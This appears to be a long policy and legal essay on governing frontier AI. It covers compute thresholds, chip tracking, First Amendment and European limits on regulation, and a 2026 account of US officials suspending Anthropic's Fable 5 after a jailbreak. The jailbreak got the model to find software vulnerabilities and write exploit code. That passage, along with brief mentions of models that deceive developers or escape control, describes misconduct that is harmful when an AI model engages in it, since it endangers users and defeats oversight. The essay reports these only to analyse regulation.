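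Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. For example, a regulator can't tell in advance how many untracked chips would be too many. He recommends tracking chips now and encouraging small buyers to rent them from large data centres instead of owning them. Renting would keep the chips in a few places that are easy to inspect, but it would make small developers depend on a handful of cloud companies.

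### Training in many places, and thinking for longer

Compute controls also rely on large training runs happening at large sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe two ways this is changing: one organisation can spread a run over several clusters, or contributors can pool chips they own separately. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down, but pooling could also stop a few companies from controlling all the powerful models. Such runs are still tiny by frontier standards, so they are a bigger problem if a control has to last ten years rather than two.

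A regulator could respond by lowering the size at which a cluster needs monitoring. The strictest published proposal exempts only clusters with less computing power than about 16 H100s, which would cost around $640,000. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, 16 H100s will be enough to match today's 10²⁶-operation training run a little over three years from now, or about ten years from now if it improves 2.1-fold a year.

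*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists what a regulator might monitor to find hidden training on small clusters, including power and water consumption, satellite images, heat from buildings and internet traffic. Looking at a warehouse from space hardly affects anyone's privacy, but a search of internet traffic for suspicious patterns has to cover innocent people as well. Barnett also mentions that internet providers could look for such patterns, though he first lists a milder option, limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have.

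The second change is that developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it work on each question for longer. This is called inference scaling, where inference means running a trained model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ if the model did more work each time someone used it. That would cut the number of chips needed for a 100-day training run from 29,000 to 290. None of the existing thresholds the paper examines counts this extra work.

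The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), calls this a big challenge for compute thresholds but argues that they still have some use, because many methods stop helping after a certain point. Someone who gave an old model 100,000 times as much computing power might be unable to use most of it. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long periods of work.

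Regulators could also count all the compute used to develop and run a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers could keep this count, but acknowledges that it would be more intrusive, because someone would have to learn what customers are using the compute for. A training run is one project at one company, whereas inference, or running the model, includes answering the questions that hundreds of millions of people ask every week, some about their health and their marriages. If only very large amounts of inference are dangerous, regulators may be able to ignore nearly all of this use, since the dangerous uses would need large clusters that regulators already monitor.

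### Is compute a good measure of danger?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that policymakers are wrong to judge an AI system's danger mainly by how much computing power went into building it. It notes that the Ukrainian military uses AI models about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading AI chip. It also cites research in which an AI system for discovering medicines generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds. A compute threshold would not cover either system.

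Critics also object that governments can easily move a threshold when their priorities change, because they have never defined the harm they want to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a broad set of rules based on chips and training compute. Within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. Compute rules may also give influence to the companies that own the most compute, because regulators depend on those companies for evidence.

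Gupta and Reddie would start by testing what AI systems can do. An independent public laboratory would keep checking whether systems could, for example, design a toxic chemical or break into a computer network. If ordinary chips turned out to be enough for a dangerous task, the government would change its thresholds. Gupta and Reddie admit that developers could tailor their models to such tests, and that a central laboratory could become a bottleneck.

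Their examples are convincing about weapons in general. Limits on data centres will not stop an army from putting a small model in a drone, and supporters of compute controls do not usually claim that they will. Sastry and colleagues themselves list small, specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach. The objection is weaker for general-purpose models that might deceive their developers or do research on their own, because so far these have needed a great deal of compute.

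Capability tests also come too late to help a regulator decide whether to allow a training run. A reasonable compromise would be to use compute to decide whose models to test, and the test results to decide what to restrict. Errors in the compute threshold would then matter less, because a harmless model that crossed it would be tested rather than banned.

### The strictest scheme

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI (2025), lists what governments would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, though different plans would use different items. The list starts with tracking chip shipments, gathering chips into registered data centres and inspecting those sites. Governments could go on to restrict the release of open-weight models, limit sales of personal computers and gaming chips, and require monitoring of some of them.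 They could also ban research that makes AI more efficient, monitor AI researchers' computers, and track where key researchers are and whom they work for.

The paper rates how ready each measure is. It rates tracking researchers "high", meaning there is no technological obstacle, and monitoring through special chip hardware "low", because not even a working prototype existed. A government that had to act quickly would therefore find it easier to track researchers than to put trustworthy monitors inside chips.

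Two of the plans in the paper show how much depends on timing. In the first, world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. They then have to limit training, ban some research and possibly shut off chips. The paper expresses hope that this plan could leave consumer computers alone, but not if dangerous models had already spread or needed very little compute.

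In the second plan, governments stop the production of new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make them, and rival countries could easily check that those factories had closed. This plan would require watching the fewest people, though it would deprive hospitals, scientists and businesses of new chips for harmless work. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades without any control over existing chips or research. Their estimate seems too optimistic if efficiency really improves tenfold a year, because after three years the existing chips could do what would once have taken a thousand times as many.

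*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*, a libertarian blog post, calls the proposal an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It argues that concentrating power in this way would invite corruption and abuse, and might do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. It recommends private certification, liability insurance and safety research by open communities instead, but acknowledges that central control may work better in a short crisis. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, published in Merion West, adds that when basic freedoms are at stake, the burden of proof falls on those who want new state powers.

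Barnett and colleagues do not deny that their measures would greatly expand government authority, but argue that controlling a dangerous AI system after its release would require "much more invasive measures" and might be impossible. Early control of a few sites could therefore mean less intrusion overall. MIRI adds that a ban would still leave people much of what they want from AI. In its *Summary* (2026), it expects many activities to remain legal during a long moratorium, such as using specialised AI to solve medical problems.

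The reply is a good defence of chip tracking and inspections, which monitor companies and buildings. It also shows a weakness in the libertarian alternative, since voluntary certification does nothing about developers who refuse it. But it does not justify following researchers around. The state would be watching them because of what they know, without any evidence that they had broken a rule, which clearly fails the fourth test.

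Barnett thinks, however, that governments would probably need some of the controls on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, because new methods would otherwise make the compute limits useless. He suggests regular interviews with researchers as one way to enforce them, and notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier. That makes enforcement easier for now, but AI systems already do a growing share of this research. A ban on finding or sharing more efficient algorithms would also restrict what people may investigate and publish, which chip controls were supposed to avoid.

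## What do constitutions and courts allow?

American courts would probably accept most controls on chips and data centres but strike down a law that made whole fields of AI research secret. Licensing falls in between, and the outcome would depend on details such as deadlines and appeals. These are predictions, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software, or the text a language model produces, counts as speech, so lawyers have to reason from cases about encryption, newspapers, film censorship and the hydrogen bomb.

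The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". How hard a law is to defend depends on what it restricts:

- Ordinary economic rules need only a conceivable legitimate reason (rational-basis review). The government nearly always wins.
- A rule that burdens speech regardless of its content has to serve an important interest and fit it reasonably well (intermediate scrutiny).
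- A rule against particular content has to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary (strict scrutiny). Few such rules survive.

Because chips are hardware, courts normally judge controls on them by the test that is easiest for the government to pass. Models are harder to classify, because courts may treat training algorithms, weights and outputs differently.

### Code and weights

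Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export it, and at first said the same about his academic paper. A court later ruled, by two votes to one, that the export rules violated his freedom of speech. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people as well as computers to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can control a machine. The majority replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, and that this could not give officials the power to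 censor speech. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech, because most people who export it want it to work and have no interest in discussing it.

Mark and Scher apply the same reasoning to AI. Engineers write training algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them to students, but nobody reads or debates a trillion weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine can execute, and read the Ninth Circuit's opinion as denying protection to object code. But the opinion ruled only on source code, and it isn't binding, because the full court withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its export rules before the judges could rule again.

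Two other appeals courts gave the government more room to regulate code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the judges agreed that source code is protected, but said courts should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a publisher had posted a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did.

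For open-weight models, *Corley* may matter more than whether weights are speech. Suppose Congress banned the publication of weights that give real help with biological weapons. Even if a court thought publishing weights was partly expressive, it could follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the weights can do. Mark and Scher cite later cases in which judges upheld controls on software for simulating nuclear reactions and on files for 3D-printed guns.

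The case for leaving weights unprotected has gaps, though. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which is close to how Bernstein used his code. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) also mentions developers who proudly advertise "uncensored" models, and who could argue that the weights express a view about what people should be allowed to ask.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

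A safety law may have to restrict model outputs, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. If a model's outputs are protected speech, the restriction is based on content, and courts would apply strict scrutiny.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues by elimination:

1. The AI has no constitutional rights, so the answer cannot be its own protected speech.
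2. The answer is not the developer's speech. Developers build a system that can express almost anything, can't predict what it will write, and would disagree with much of it. They are like parents, who do not speak through their children.
3. It is not the user's speech either, because people ask a model for something they have not already thought of.
4. A company's speech rights come from the people in it. If the answer is not any person's speech, the company cannot turn it into protected speech.

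Salib still thinks AI outputs deserve some protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and use them as tools for their own speech. But he argues that a law restricting outputs burdens human speech only indirectly, so the government has an easier test to pass.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, agree that an AI program has no rights and that the developer's claim is uncertain. They base their argument mainly on the rights of listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on foreign propaganda sent by post because it violated the rights of the Americans who would have received it. Readers' rights would likewise prevent the government from banning Aristotle's works, even though dead people have no constitutional rights. If a state banned AI output that criticised the government, they argue, readers would lose arguments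 they might find persuasive, regardless of who or what composed them.

Both sides accept that listeners have rights, but they disagree about how much protection those rights require. The example of banning criticism is a good reason not to set that protection very low, because a government could use a weak test to control what hundreds of millions of people read.

Others think developers have strong rights of their own. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social-media company's choices about what to show users as a form of editing. He argues that choosing training data and setting guardrails are similar. But Volokh notes that four justices in that case wondered whether decisions made by an AI deserve the same protection as human ones. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) argues that courts should use the evidence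 in each case to decide how far an output traces back to people. He thinks the output of current chatbots still does.

Trial judges have only started to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversations with an AI character. In May 2025 the judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes this as a "punt". The judge also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the output. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a similar dispute over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says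 ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

*If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum 2026) raises a practical objection to Salib's position. If the Constitution protects human text but not machine text, somebody has to tell them apart. Suppose a campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing its own posts. It is unclear whether those posts are the volunteer's speech. Software for detecting AI writing is unreliable, and OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Websites might therefore ask everyone to prove they are human before posting, which would threaten anonymous speech. This is a serious problem for rules about what people post online, but it matters much less for licensing frontier developers, because the regulator already knows that the output comes from a model. Branum accepts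 that rules for a known chatbot provider avoid the difficulty.

A narrow rule aimed at the worst dangers might survive whichever side is right. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on aiding terrorist groups that covered even training in peaceful conflict resolution, and the government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think judges could extend this reasoning to AI that helps people make biological weapons, but might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. A general ban on "harmful" or misleading answers would probably fail strict scrutiny because it would cover much ordinary political argument.

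### Stopping publication in advance

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) struck down a law that let judges close "scandalous" newspapers. The Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the chief purpose of press freedom, though it allowed rare exceptions, such as stopping the publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

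In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classification did not by itself prevent the newspaper from printing the documents, so the government needed a court order. The Supreme Court refused it by six votes to three. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat these words as the test for a research-secrecy scheme, but they come from an opinion that only one other justice joined. In its short opinion, the Court said that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

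The main case the government won, at least for a time, is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A trial judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, reasoning that free speech would be worthless to people killed in a nuclear war. The order lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional, and the magazine printed the article.

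An AI secrecy law would therefore rest on one trial judge's decision in a case the government abandoned. To stop a publication, officials would have to show that the particular paper would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A paper on how to train models ten times as efficiently would lead to a catastrophe only if someone obtained chips and used the method to train a dangerous model, and that model then escaped control or helped someone do harm. Each step makes the damage less direct and less certain. The government would have a much stronger case for suppressing a paper with tested instructions for making a pandemic virus.

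Mark and Scher therefore advise against blanket bans on research. They note that the secrecy rules for nuclear research are still in force partly because courts have hardly examined them. Officials avoid prosecuting leaks of this data because a public trial might reveal more secrets.

The government has more power to restrict what people publish if they have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publishing it. Congress could attach secrecy conditions to government contracts or to access to classified test results. Companies can also keep their own algorithms secret without raising a First Amendment issue, and leading developers already do. A law requiring secrecy would therefore mostly affect universities and open-weight developers, who have the strongest claim to be taking part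 in public debate.

### When is a licence acceptable?

A licensing law can also be a prior restraint, but the courts have long accepted some licences for speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required three safeguards: the board could delay a film only for a short, specified time, it had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to decide quickly.

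The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed all three. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Courts could not review a refusal. The only standard was whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The Ninth Circuit found evidence that people in the field had begun censoring themselves for fear of offending the officials who decided on licences.

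The same opinion explains why a building permit is different. A city could misuse its planning powers against a hostile newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but it would rarely have the chance, whereas the encryption officials reviewed scientific expression all the time. A permit for a data centre is much closer to a building permit, while a licence for every new model is closer to the encryption rules, since officials would repeatedly decide what a small group of companies could publish.

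Mark and Scher think model licensing could survive a court challenge if the law set clear standards for approval, required a prompt decision, allowed court review and made the government justify a refusal. A court might not insist on all these safeguards if it considered the licensing system content-neutral. But they point out that today's safety tests mostly examine text, so judges could see the tests as regulating content.

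Mark and Scher also want developers to prove that their models are safe. But if courts treat a model's release as speech, they may not allow the law to put that burden of proof on developers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this problem because it puts the burden on the government. A possible compromise is for the developer to supply the test results and for the government to prove from them that release would be too dangerous.

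### Who has the authority?

Even a measure that respects free speech is unlawful if the official who imposes it lacks the authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal because Congress had not clearly authorised the environmental agency to reshape the energy market. Under this "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive, but they must decide for themselves what the law means.

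Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so licensing frontier models is almost certainly a major question. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license them without a new law. Requiring a new law protects democratic control, because elected legislators have to vote on the powers and publish them. It also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, since the government cannot simply adapt an old statute when a new danger appears.

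A memo from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, looks for existing powers that could do part of the job. The most promising is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has repeatedly broadened. It has several relevant parts:

- The President can demand information from companies. President Biden relied on this power for his 2023 reporting rules on large models.
- The President can require companies to put certain contracts first, and can allocate materials and services. In theory, officials could give scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.
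- The President can approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims. Developers could agree to limit how quickly their training runs grow.

Critics of the 2023 rules argued that the Act is meant to increase production, not restrict it. The argument is legally dubious according to the memo, but Mark and Scher find it largely convincing. Their disagreement matters more for restrictions on release than for reporting requirements. The President has broad power to collect information but cannot use it to forbid a company to publish a model. Weights are not a scarce material either, because anyone who has them can copy them. Congress designed the contract power to increase supply, and officials used it that way during the pandemic to get more masks and ventilators. The Act's 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so later uses depend on Congress extending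 it again.

Export law works well for chips and can cover software and data. "Export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, the main export regulations generally do not cover software that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing. Officials could therefore use these regulations to stop a company from sending a model's secret weights to a foreign customer, but generally not to stop it from releasing them to the public.

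The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from releasing a model to Americans. It also exempts "informational materials", which is partly why two federal judges blocked restrictions on the app TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that model weights are exempt too.

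Even under a new statute, rulemaking could be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer the comments. The American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is less than half as long, so a rule could be well out of date before it took effect.

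Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 government study found that about a third of rules were issued without advance notice. But comments let outsiders tell a regulator that it has misunderstood a technology or favoured a large company. It would be safer to let an urgent rule take effect at once and expire after a few months unless the agency has considered comments and renewed it.

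### What is a refused developer owed?

The Constitution also requires due process before the federal government takes away someone's liberty or property. This usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much of a burden extra safeguards would put on the government.

A company that already has a licence is in a stronger position than a first-time applicant. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university teacher whose one-year contract had ended had no right to a hearing, because he was not entitled to another contract. By contrast, *Bell v. Burson* (1971) required Georgia to hold a hearing on possible fault before it suspended an uninsured driver's licence. An AI law should therefore state when a developer becomes entitled to train or sell a model. Mark and Scher suggest licences that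 lapse unless the developer renews them, which would limit the entitlement. But a company whose licence is about to expire may be reluctant to criticise the regulator.

In an emergency, a government can act before it holds a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food without first hearing from the owner. A regulator could probably suspend a model that people were using to carry out attacks, then hold a hearing within days. It would still need evidence that the danger was urgent.

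Regulators also have to treat similar developers alike. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked others for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her claim of unequal treatment proceed. If a regulator refuses one company's model and approves a rival's, it should have test results that explain the difference. A refused developer might also demand compensation for what it spent on a model it cannot sell, a question Mark and Scher leave open.

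### Europe: freedom of science and proportionality

The First Amendment does not mention research, but European constitutional texts do. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares scientific research "free of constraint" and protects academic freedom. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had pushed Central European University to move to Vienna.

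The protection is not absolute. Article 52 of the Charter allows a limit if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. Judges usually assess proportionality in steps:

1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Can it help to achieve that aim?
3. Would a milder measure work equally well?
4. Is the burden reasonable compared with the benefit?

An EU law that banned research on making AI training more efficient would pass the first step of the proportionality test, because preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim. The second step, showing that the law would help achieve that aim, would be harder if researchers elsewhere continued to publish the same findings. At the third, the government would have to explain why it could not control large training runs instead. A rule that made developers test very large models before release would do much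 better, since it would leave nearly all research alone.

Germany's Basic Law appears stricter. Article 5(3) guarantees freedom of research and teaching and, unlike the guarantee of press freedom in the same article, has no clause allowing ordinary laws to limit it. Only another constitutional value can justify a restriction. One such value is the right to life and physical integrity, which the state has a duty to protect. A law against research that could cause mass deaths would therefore have a constitutional basis, but a law meant only to keep German industry ahead of its rivals would not.

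German and EU courts have accepted precautions against uncertain dangers. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of fields planted with them, even though scientists had not settled the long-term effects. In 2002 EU judges upheld a ban on using an antibiotic in animal feed before the risk to people was certain, but they added that a purely hypothetical risk would not be enough. European governments may therefore find it easier than the American government to justify early restrictions on a technology, as long as they can show a scientific basis for concern.

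German law also has a way to keep rules from going out of date. In its 1978 Kalkar decision on a nuclear reactor, Germany's Constitutional Court held that parliament must make the fundamental decisions itself, a requirement similar to the major questions doctrine. But it allowed parliament to require safety according to the current "state of science and technology" and leave the details to regulators. An AI statute could do the same, letting officials update safety tests without a new law.

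Germany's Basic Law forbids censorship, which the country's constitutional court understands as official review of a work before publication. If judges applied that ban to scientific papers, they would probably strike down a rule requiring every AI researcher to submit papers for approval, however good the government's reasons.

The ratings below are rough estimates of how likely an American court is to strike down each measure. Except in the last row, they assume that legislators have passed a clear statute.

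| Measure | US legal risk | What the American case would turn on | Main question in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Low | Whether officials ask for facts they need | Do the reports reveal more than necessary? |
| Chip tracking and data-centre permits | Low | Little, since this is ordinary economic regulation | Does the threshold catch harmless computing? |
| Licence to release a closed model | Medium | Deadlines, court review and the burden of proof | Would checks after release work as well? |
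| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | Medium | Whether judges see a rule about function, as in *Corley* | Does the ban help if foreign models are available? |
| Ban on outputs that help with biological weapons | Low to medium | How narrowly legislators define the outputs | Does it block legitimate medical research? |
| General ban on harmful outputs | High | Strict scrutiny of a broad rule about content | Is the rule clear and proportionate? |
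| Emergency suspension of a model | Low to medium | Evidence of urgency and a prompt hearing | Is the order temporary and open to appeal? |
| Secrecy for a whole field of AI research | Very high | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Would control of training be a milder alternative? |
| Compulsory approval of models without a statute | High | The major questions doctrine | Does the restriction have any basis in law? |

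## What happened when the United States controlled AI releases without a statute?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and got OpenAI to hold back another, without a new law. The public lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days and had to wait 13 days longer than OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6. Officials wrote rules for reviewing later models before release but had not published them by mid-October.

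| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal basis | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models | Executive order that named no particular statute | No end date |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | 30 June |
| 25 June | The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | 9 July |
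| 14 July | The White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | The June order | No end date announced |
| 4 August | Officials and companies discussed a secret review framework | The June order | No end date announced |
| Late September | Six companies signed a safety accord | None, only a promise | First deadlines on 31 December |

### A voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, officials gave its aims as better cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government computers, but one section told officials to design a review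 of frontier models within 60 days:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
- It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget.
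- The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

One section of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A White House official later cited this clause as a ban on licensing, but it only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence. The order leaves agencies' other powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

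Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights in court, so a developer could not sue if officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it for cyber defence.

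At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on, the company needed a government licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

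The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code.

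If that is right, the ban kept very little from attackers. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, and officials did not publish evidence of their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of releasing Fable recklessly.

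Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

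Anthropic had to offer promises as well as a filter. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department's letter ending the controls relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. It thus used an order about two models to gain influence over all the company's later ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

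### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who writes for Lawfare, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework for the order.

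The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That statute seems a better fit, but it leaves open whether using Fable involves an export at all.

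Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese companies of this. The essay answers that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with a lot of effort, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export. Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for publicly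 available software.

No court had time to settle these questions while the controls were in force. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Such cases are hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

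### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials mentioned security concerns but invoked no legal power.

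OpenAI agreed, and launched GPT-5.6 the next day for about 20 companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared their names with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

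CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released it to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

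The official was right about the law, since OpenAI would not have broken any rule by refusing. But when the request arrived, Fable had been off the market for 13 days because of a letter that gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes' warning. OpenAI had good reason to think it might receive a similar letter if it refused, which made the request hard to treat as optional even if officials made no threat.

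### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would share newly discovered software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War run it. The White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle in its announcement as a way to find and patch flaws faster than attackers can use them, and said it relied on existing legal powers. The announcement did not mention approving customers or models.

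That Friday, however, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the organisations that received their most powerful cyber models, according to two people familiar with the matter. One source said the White House would use Gold Eagle to decide which companies could have new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeated the report and included a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

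The June order partly explains how each side could believe its own version. It invited developers to select trusted partners together with the government, so officials were entitled to give an opinion on the lists. Whether a developer could overrule them is unknown, and nobody has published an example of one that tried.

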